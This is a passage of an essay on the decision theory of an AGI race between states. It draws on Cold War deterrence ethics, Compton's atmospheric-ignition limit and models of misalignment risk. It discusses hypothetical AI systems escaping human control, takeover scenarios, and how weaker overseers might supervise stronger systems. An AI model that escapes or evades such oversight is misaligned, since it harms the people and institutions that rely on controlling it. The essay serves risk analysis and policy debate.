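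But people who think the risk is very high often doubt that going slower would help much, so they can't also assume that racing adds ten points. One way to allow for this is to suppose that racing doubles the odds of catastrophe. A 10% risk then becomes 18%, a 50% risk becomes 67%, and an 80% risk becomes 89%. Racing adds fewer points at 80% than at 50% (9 rather than 17), but it destroys a larger share of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe (44% rather than a third). So the starting level matters even when racing adds fewer points, except to someone who thinks that the pace has no effect.

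If the starting risk of misalignment is high, a Chinese project would usually be dangerous too. That is why racing still came out slightly better in niplav's model, even at much higher odds of catastrophe for everyone.

### A risk that comes back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the danger of misalignment can return at every stage after AGI is first switched on. Estimates of the risk often sound as if they cover only that first event.

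Small risks add up quickly when they recur. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of escaping control for good. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

If haste raises the risk per generation from 2% to 4%, the total risk over the whole series rises by about fifteen percentage points, to 34%. A developer who looked at only one launch would see an increase of two points.

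Early success could make later failures more likely. Rendall and colleagues fear that governments and companies would become complacent once they appeared to have aligned AGI. They see the same complacency about nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as though deterrence will work forever. They also warn that an aligned system might not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

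People could lose control to AI even if no system is misaligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list one possibility in which every AI does what its user wants, but companies and governments that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until people no longer direct their own institutions. Estimates of the risk of misaligned takeover don't include this scenario, even though racing would probably make it more likely by giving societies less time to adapt.

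The calculation above is too pessimistic because it treats the risk from each generation as independent. If the 2% expresses doubt about whether a general method of alignment works, and the method either works for every generation or fails on the first, the risk over ten generations is still 2%. Each success would then be a reason to trust the next system more. The actual risk is presumably somewhere between these two estimates, since success with one system is some evidence that the method will work on the next, but the next will be harder to align.

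The added risk also depends on how long the haste lasts. A country that held back would still go through the same ten generations, but more slowly. If racing secured a decisive lead after three generations, the winner could take more care with the other seven. The total risk would then be about 23%, and haste would have added five percentage points instead of fifteen. Supporters of racing who expect the race to end can fairly use the smaller figure. But if no single system settles who dominates, the race may continue long after the first AGI, and the larger figure is more accurate. In either case, using the estimate for one launch is hard to defend.

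### Extinction as one more defeat

A comparison with correct probabilities can still mislead if it misjudges how bad an outcome is. The survival-minded state in Katzke and Futerman's example, for instance, treats loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad.

Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who observed that no nation can outlive humanity, so a state that wants to survive should want to remove threats to everyone. Sears thought it a problem for realism that states so often fail to do this. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may knowingly leave such a threat in place if removing it would expose the state to a more likely one. They contrast this reasoning with that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

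Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar simplification. They acknowledge in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, but set this aside. Including it could change their result a lot. In their final table, a country gets 0 if it holds back alone and 1 if both race. The 1 is an average over very different outcomes, including extinction. If extinction is bad enough to lower that average to −1, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and the two countries no longer need to trust each other.

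However, a country that holds back alone can still be destroyed in a catastrophe caused by its rival, so treating extinction as worse should also lower the payoff of 0 for holding back. If extinction is just as likely when one country races as when both do, the two payoffs fall by the same amount, and racing remains the better response to a racing rival. The severity of extinction therefore affects the decision only to the extent that holding back changes the chance of extinction.

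Even a government that considers only its own people, and not the deaths of foreigners or the loss of later generations, has reason to score extinction as worse than defeat. Extinction would kill its citizens, while most defeats leave a conquered nation's citizens alive. Scoring the two equally makes sense only if one is judging the outcome for the state as an institution, or expects the victor's rule to be both permanent and about as bad as extinction.

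This seems to be the most serious understatement, at least in national payoff tables, but it is an error in v. Someone who has already set v at 0.9 because extinction is so much worse than defeat has corrected it, and shouldn't also raise p for the same reason.

### Estimates from interested parties

Much of what Americans hear about the race comes from companies that would gain from it. A 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues traces how the technology industry has used Chinese competition to argue for government contracts, looser regulation and export controls. One of those colleagues also wrote Transformer's history of the idea, which draws on the paper.

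According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Anthropic and Google also stressed international competition in their submissions.

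Opponents of regulation use the argument too. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. The head of a trade organization, quoted in Lawfare, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "important in the race against China". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

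We learn less from a claim that China is close behind when the speaker profits from making it, but the claim may still be true. Suppose you think it equally likely that China is close behind or far behind. If an independent analyst would report a close race 90% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, such a report should raise your estimate from 50% to 82%. If a company would report it 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it isn't, its report should raise your estimate only to 53%. The company's report is very weak evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 50%.

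Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Privileged information is a particular problem for estimating p, because outsiders rely heavily on the companies' own tests and incident reports to judge how dangerous the systems are. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to interpret its tests generously.

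However, these interests don't all favour the same position. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic supports them. Amodei writes that people have accused his company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators when it publicises AI's dangers. Alarming descriptions can make a product seem powerful, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, and that the foundation previously gave OpenAI $30 million. It also grants that some supporters of the race sincerely believe in it.

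It is sensible to rely less on what any of these people say and more on evidence others can check, such as chip counts and data centres visible from space. That works fairly well for q but much less well for p, because few outsiders can inspect the systems or the training that produced them.

### When catastrophe strikes everyone anyway

The best case that comparisons overstate the misalignment term starts from a fact that its critics also stress, which is that an AI catastrophe would not stop at the border. Tan models two states that are deciding whether to launch AGI. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and I the cost of launching. If the loser gets nothing from the winner's success, the payoffs are

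launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting one from the other leaves only πV − I, so a state prefers to launch first whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

With an 80% chance of safety, a launch cost of 1 and a D of 10, launching beats letting the rival launch once V passes 1.25. But launching is better than a world with no AGI only if 0.8V − 2 − 1 > 0, or V > 3.75. Between those values lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where each state launches even though it expects to be worse off than if neither had. If D rises to 100, the upper limit rises to 26.25 while the lower one stays at 1.25, so greater danger widens the region without making either state less willing to launch.

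Nuclear deterrence differs from an AGI race because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, and its reason to wait grows stronger the worse a nuclear war would be. Waiting doesn't protect a state whose rival is about to launch an AI that could kill everyone.

A state can ignore the part of the risk that it can't change, but an article published by the Lowy Institute goes too far in concluding that the rational move is to ignore the risk altogether. The cancellation depends on using the same π in both lines, which assumes that the rival's AI will be no safer if the other side holds back. In Tan's own model, safety improves with research time. Suppose that a rival under less pressure takes longer and its chance of safety rises from 80% to 90%. The size of the catastrophe then becomes a reason not to launch first again, because launching first is better only if V is above 2.5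 when D is 10, and above 13.75 when D is 100.

The same term can also push towards racing. If a state thinks that its rival is less careful, it has an additional reason to launch first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety).

With D at 10 and a rival whose AI is only 70% likely to be safe, the premium is 1. That covers the whole cost of launching, so the state would launch first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Here the fear of misalignment is the reason to race, and a comparison that counts only p leaves out r. Tan notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified their companies' efforts in roughly this way. But each side can believe it is the more careful one, and they can't both be right, so the people most worried about catastrophe may hurry the most.

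Whether one country's restraint reduces the total risk therefore depends on how its rival responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that most of the dangers are present anyway if an adversary is racing, but reply that a country can influence whether its adversary races. Abraham and colleagues found that danger can sustain restraint, but they modelled a choice between pace and caution before AGI is ready, whereas Tan's states are already racing and must decide whether to launch. The cancellation effect is strongest in the final days of a race, so it is a poor reason for a country to start racing.

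### Milder outcomes and untested forecasts

The term would also be too large if the results of losing control were often tolerable. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who suggest that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational, and one who thinks that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. Rendall and colleagues are unconvinced, because philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral truths, and an AI might recognize those truths without caring about them.

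A modest chance of a good ending reduces the expected harm only slightly. If a quarter of the cases in which people lose control leave a world worth 0.6, and the rest are worth 0, a 20% risk of losing control does as much harm as a 17% risk of extinction. The comparisons would badly overstate the harm from misalignment only if good endings were both common and worth a lot.

A more general complaint is that nobody who estimates the risk has a record of getting such estimates right, and nobody can build one, because humanity can go extinct only once. In a 2023 review of the evidence that Rendall and colleagues quote, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it didn't exist. Evidence has accumulated since then, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are probably right that nothing can settle the matter until sufficiently capable systems exist.

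Forecasts about the pace of AI, which are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, have changed a lot in a short time. In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that by November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. If specialists can be that surprised in three months, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe should carry wide margins of error. But this surprise was toward more danger, so it doesn't support the idea that they habitually exaggerate.

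James Fearon, a political scientist, has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The lack of a track record is a reason to distrust a precise estimate of 2% as much as one of 60%. The same applies to v, because no forecast of what a government does with a decisive strategic advantage has ever been tested.

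## How should a state choose when it cannot know the odds?

Nobody has been able to test the estimates in the AGI comparison, but scientists, philosophers and officials faced a similar choice during the Second World War and the Cold War, when they weighed rule by an enemy against a danger to everyone. Some of them tried to work out how to choose without reliable probabilities, and the rules they discussed lead to conflicting conclusions about an AGI race.

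### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release more energy, perhaps enough to burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan, where his superior Arthur Compton was on holiday.

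Compton later described his reaction in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In Buck's account, he decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of burning the atmosphere was below three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower.

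Compton's number is doubtful. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. The wartime report on the problem gives strong physical reasons why the atmosphere would not burn, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". In an interview reproduced in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe says Compton never saw the calculations that had reassured everyone else.

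Buck may also have misunderstood Compton, as Bethe believed. Nautilus adds that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected an article that showed him gambling with humanity's future, though he had only three years to do so before he died. Later writers disagree about the figure itself. Horgan gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on how well people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

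All these figures are tiny compared with the risks in the AGI debate. Roussel and colleagues assign a 15% risk to a racing side, which is 50,000 times three in a million and 5,000 times the largest of these figures.

By other standards, Compton's limit was lax. Kent multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. With the six billion people alive when he wrote, a risk of three in a million amounts to an average of 18,000 deaths. British rules for nuclear waste did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. The same standard, applied to the world's population, would allow a risk of only about one in a million billion per year. But Kent was writing about particle colliders, which offer much smaller benefits than defeating Hitler did, and he accepts that large benefits can justify some risk.

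On the scale from the AGI comparison, a bomb was worth building if the risk it added was smaller than the reduction in the chance of Nazi victory multiplied by 1 − v, where v is the value of a Nazi victory. If v was 0.8, Compton's limit of three in a million makes sense only if the bomb reduced the chance of that victory by 15 in a million. If the bomb reduced it by even one percentage point, the limit implies a v of 0.9997. So Compton either thought Nazi rule was a very small loss compared with extinction or, more likely, never did the calculation.

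His rule also leaves out r, the risk from the rival's own project. If a bomb could have burned the atmosphere, a German bomb would have burned it too. American restraint could therefore have protected humanity only if Germany might fail to build a bomb, or might notice the danger and stop. German scientists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and Germany had largely dropped out of the race, putting its money into rockets instead.

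A limit of three in a million would forbid almost any AGI project, whether hurried or careful. It would not help a state decide what to do about a rival that ignored the limit.

### Red or dead

Once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, the choice between enemy rule and a danger to everyone became a lasting political question. In 1958, the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that world communism would be a lesser evil than a nuclear war that ended humanity. In 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, he had been among those who suggested a preventive war against the Soviet Union. His opinion of communism need not have changed, and the same v could support both positions, because a war in 1948 carried little risk of ending humanity and a war in 1958 carried much more.

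Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and determined anti-communist, opened a debate with Russell in April 1958 by publishing "Foreign Policy for Survival" in *The New Leader*. That July, the magazine printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" together with Hook's answer, "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

Hook (1962) later called it absurd to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. The balance of terror had prevented both, and it might last until the two sides could agree to disarm under inspection. He also warned that people in the West who gave up their weapons might end up "both Red and Dead". A country that lets its rival win the AGI race could likewise suffer both defeat and catastrophe if the rival then loses control of its AI.

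Hook also thought that communist rule would be hard to reverse. Resistance movements under Hitler could draw hope from countries that were still free or still fighting. A communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would face no such countries and could threaten to destroy any town that sheltered the resistance. Hook added that people who had disarmed to avoid destruction would have the same reason to give in again. His argument about nuclear weapons is close to the modern argument about AI and lock-in.

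Some people went much further than Hook. In a passage from his autobiography reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell recalls his horror when Eleanor Roosevelt said in a television discussion that she would prefer the destruction of the human race to its surrender to communism. That preference puts v below 0 on the scale used here.

McMahan (1986) gives a good answer in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* to anyone who holds this view for the sake of liberty. If the Soviets won, people who would rather die than live under their rule could still choose death, whereas a nuclear war would take the choice away from people who would rather live. Soviet victory would therefore leave more people able to get what they preferred. This argument would fail against a regime that could keep people alive against their will, which future technology might allow.

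McMahan also saw that no policy lets a state simply choose between nuclear war and Soviet domination. He argued that America should give up nuclear deterrence because doing so would reduce the chance of nuclear war and would not raise the chance of Soviet domination by a significantly larger amount. He admitted that the argument would be weaker if deterrence were already very safe, because giving it up would then remove little risk of war and could still raise the chance of domination considerably. A case for restraint in AI likewise depends on how much risk restraint would remove.

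Like Parfit, he gave most weight to the generations that would never exist if humanity died out. He also considered how Soviet domination would look from countries outside the conflict. He asked whether a dissident would really have preferred Iran under the American-backed Shah to communist Poland. He thought that for many people, life under Soviet domination might be no worse than the life they already had.

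### Lackey and Kavka

The philosopher Douglas Lackey made an expected-value case against nuclear deterrence in "Missiles and Morals" (1982), which he summarizes in a later paper (Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*). He compared deterrence with unilateral American nuclear disarmament. The most likely nuclear war under deterrence would involve both sides, while the most likely one after disarmament would be a one-sided Soviet attack. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least 15 times as many people.

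Judged by lives lost, deterrence is justified only if it makes nuclear war more than 15 times less likely. For example, if a disarmed America had a 15% chance of being attacked, the chance of war under deterrence would have to be below 1%. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that safe, so he concluded that it was wrong.

Lackey defends multiplying deaths by their probability with a story about a dictator who holds 100 prisoners. The dictator might execute one prisoner at random, or take a one in 100 chance of killing them all. Each prisoner has a 1% chance of death either way, and so has little reason to prefer one method to the other. But extinction would also prevent future lives, so Lackey's method, which counts only deaths, is too favourable to the option that risks extinction.

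A ratio of 15 would put v at about 0.93, if we treat the one-sided attack as the defeat and the two-sided war as the catastrophe. But a rival could win an AGI race without killing anyone, and counting only deaths would then put v at 1, however oppressive the rival's government was. Critics of Lackey's argument worried that a disarmed America would be open to nuclear blackmail, which also might kill nobody. Lackey says he dealt with such effects elsewhere, but the factor of 15 does not include them.

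In 1985 he also noted that the countries practising nuclear deterrence had only 33% of the world's population. Everyone else bore some of the risk, had no say in it and could not impose a similar risk in return. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people today, so outsiders would bear an even larger share of the danger from an AGI race.

Gregory Kavka defended deterrence with a different rule, first in 1980 and then in his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. He thought nuclear war would be a worse disaster than Soviet domination, but that deterrence was less likely to lead to war than disarmament was to lead to domination.

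Kavka thought the usual rules handled this choice badly. Calculating expected value requires numbers that nobody had. Maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities, but it also makes no use of what we do know about them. If nuclear war is the worst outcome and only deterrence can lead to it, maximin favours disarmament no matter how unlikely the war is.

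Kavka proposed a disaster avoidance principle, which is to choose the option with the smaller chance of leading to any disaster. To use it, a government needs to know only which option is more likely to end in disaster, not how likely either one is. Kavka judged that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament, and concluded that deterrence was morally permissible.

The principle is plausible only if both outcomes are disasters, the state can't reliably estimate their probabilities but can still tell which is likelier, and the greater disaster isn't vastly worse than the lesser one. Without that last condition, a state following the principle would choose a 10% chance of extinction over an 11% chance of a brief and mild occupation, which is hard to accept.

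### The three rules applied to AGI

The table applies each rule to four situations, with v at 0.8. In the last column, both misaligned catastrophe and rival victory count as disasters. The brackets show the figure for racing, followed by the figure for restraint.

| Situation | Expected value | Maximin | Kavka's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing decides who wins. The home side's risk is 10%, and the rival is certain to keep control | Race (0.90, 0.80) | Hold back | Race (10%, 100%) |
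| Racing decides who wins. The home side's risk is 40% and the rival's is 15% | Hold back (0.60, 0.68) | Tie | Race (40%, 100%) |
| Racing cuts q from 30% to 10% and raises everyone's risk from 10% to 20% | Hold back (0.78, 0.85) | Tie | Race (28%, 37%) |
| A week's delay raises q from 0 to 2% and cuts the home side's risk from 20% to 10%. The rival's risk is 20% | Hold back (0.80, 0.89) | Tie | Hold back (20%, 12%) |

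Maximin is nearly useless here. The worst outcome is the same under either policy, because a state that holds back can still suffer a misalignment catastrophe caused by its rival. The rule favours holding back only in the first row, where the rival is certain to keep control. The Cold War was closer to that case, because giving up nuclear weapons seemed to rule out a two-sided nuclear war.

Kavka's principle favours racing in three of the four rows, but only if rival victory counts as a disaster. Avoiding every disaster then means maximizing the home side's chance of building AGI first and keeping control of it, which is the same as maximizing expected value with v at 0. If rival victory doesn't count as a disaster, the principle requires only minimizing the chance of catastrophe, which is the same as setting v at 1. It then favours restraint instead of racing in the third row, where the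 chance of catastrophe is 20% with racing and 10% with restraint.

So a government that uses Kavka's principle still has to judge how bad defeat would be. It must decide whether defeat is bad enough to count as a disaster, and that yes-or-no judgment can determine which option the principle recommends.

The two versions are more useful together. Expected value changes in a straight line with v, so a policy that scores higher at both v = 0 and v = 1 also scores higher everywhere in between. The week's delay in the last row scores higher at both ends, so people who disagree completely about China's government should still support it if they accept the probabilities. In the third row, racing scores higher at one end and restraint at the other, so their disagreement about v still matters.

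AGI also fits Kavka's conditions less well than nuclear deterrence did. He thought it fairly clear which nuclear policy was more likely to end in disaster. With AGI, people disagree about this because nobody knows whether racing would raise the chance of catastrophe more than it would lower the chance of a rival's victory. Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than almost anything else also counts against treating catastrophe and a rival's victory as similarly bad, unless the rival's rule would be permanent.

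The precautionary principle, which asks governments to guard against serious dangers before the evidence is complete, has a similar purpose to Kavka's rule, and its problems are a further reason for caution about both. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that it is difficult to turn the principle into a decision rule that allows any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Without such trade-offs, a government would have to give up any amount of medicine or wealth to make a catastrophe very slightly less likely.

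Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* shows that several results of this kind apply even when uncertainty is deep, which defenders of precaution have denied. These proofs may not affect Kavka's principle directly, because it compares two disasters instead of a disaster and an ordinary good. But they make it harder to believe that a government without reliable probabilities can avoid the difficulties of expected value by using a simple rule.

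Kavka and McMahan disagreed about deterrence, but both distinguished a small arsenal from the superpowers' actual policies. Kavka thought those policies were far worse than a minimum deterrent and excluded them from his comparison. McMahan argued only that disarmament was better than deterrence as America practised it, and left open whether a small arsenal might be better than either. Defending deterrence therefore didn't mean defending the arms race. Likewise, showing that a country shouldn't drop out of AI development doesn't show that it should go as fast as it can.

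### "Better dead than Red" in an AI race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in 2025 of a double-digit risk of losing control, which would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Yet an official with less extreme views than Eleanor Roosevelt's could still accept it. In one of the earlier examples, someone who put v at 0.5 could accept a risk of up to 19.5%.

The warning is most worrying if officials drift into accepting such a risk without calculating anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a Cold War precedent. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". Suppose for simplicity that tolerating the Soviet missiles in Cuba would have carried no risk of war, and that nuclear war has a value of 0. Accepting even a one in three chance of war to remove the missiles would then make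 sense only if a world with them was worth less than two thirds as much as a world without them. It is hard to believe anyone in the White House thought so. But Kennedy may not have meant the odds literally, and he probably feared that giving way would make war more likely later.

Physicists have misjudged acceptable risks in much calmer conditions. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people worried that it might produce a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. The physicists who reviewed the danger had good theoretical reasons to dismiss it, but they also used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk. They said that one of these limits, about one in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it.

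Kent concludes that society should agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in it. A government could likewise state in advance how much risk of losing control of AGI it would accept, and who would estimate that risk. The limit would have to depend on how far behind the rival is, since a risk worth taking when China is a week behind may not be worth taking when it is a year behind. Most supporters of racing have not offered even a conditional limit.

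A limit is useful only if someone can tell when a project has passed it. The Los Alamos physicists could calculate that the air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. No such calculation exists for AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* proposes calling the chance that a superintelligence escapes control the "Compton constant" and estimating it from how often weaker overseers beat stronger systems in experiments. The paper describes its experiments as still simplified, so for now a government would have to compare its limit with a range of opinions about the risk.

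### Why racing is not like deterrence

The nuclear literature is a better guide to choosing between two evils than to the policies themselves, because deterrence and racing to AGI work differently. A country practising deterrence threatens a disaster so that it won't have to cause one. Kavka points out that when the intention behind such a threat succeeds, it prevents the situation in which the country would act on it. But a country that succeeds in a race to AGI has built the dangerous system and has to run it to gain anything from it.

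Tan gives a formula for how the fear of nuclear war discourages a first strike. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the cost of retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. Striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If π is 50% and I is 1, victory must be worth more than 12 when D is 10, and more than 102 when D is 100. If the enemy's weapons are well protected, so that π is 5%, the threshold when D is 100 rises to 1,920. In an AGI race, the cancellation effect removes D, so if the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, the threshold is 2 however large D is. The fear that helped keep the nuclear peace therefore can't be relied on to slow an AGI race, though it may help if a rival under less pressure would build safer AI.

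Deterrence also allowed an intermediate option. Kavka could recommend a small arsenal because a few protected missiles might deter an attack about as well as thousands. But a country can't get a decisive strategic advantage from a small superintelligence that it keeps switched off. The nearest equivalent is probably to stay ahead in AI that people can control, without building the system that would give it that advantage.

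The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose would restore deterrence. It would apply to building superintelligence, so if it worked, no country would build it and no sabotage would take place. But each country would have to discover the other's project before it was finished. Nuclear retaliation did not require this, because a country would know it had been attacked.
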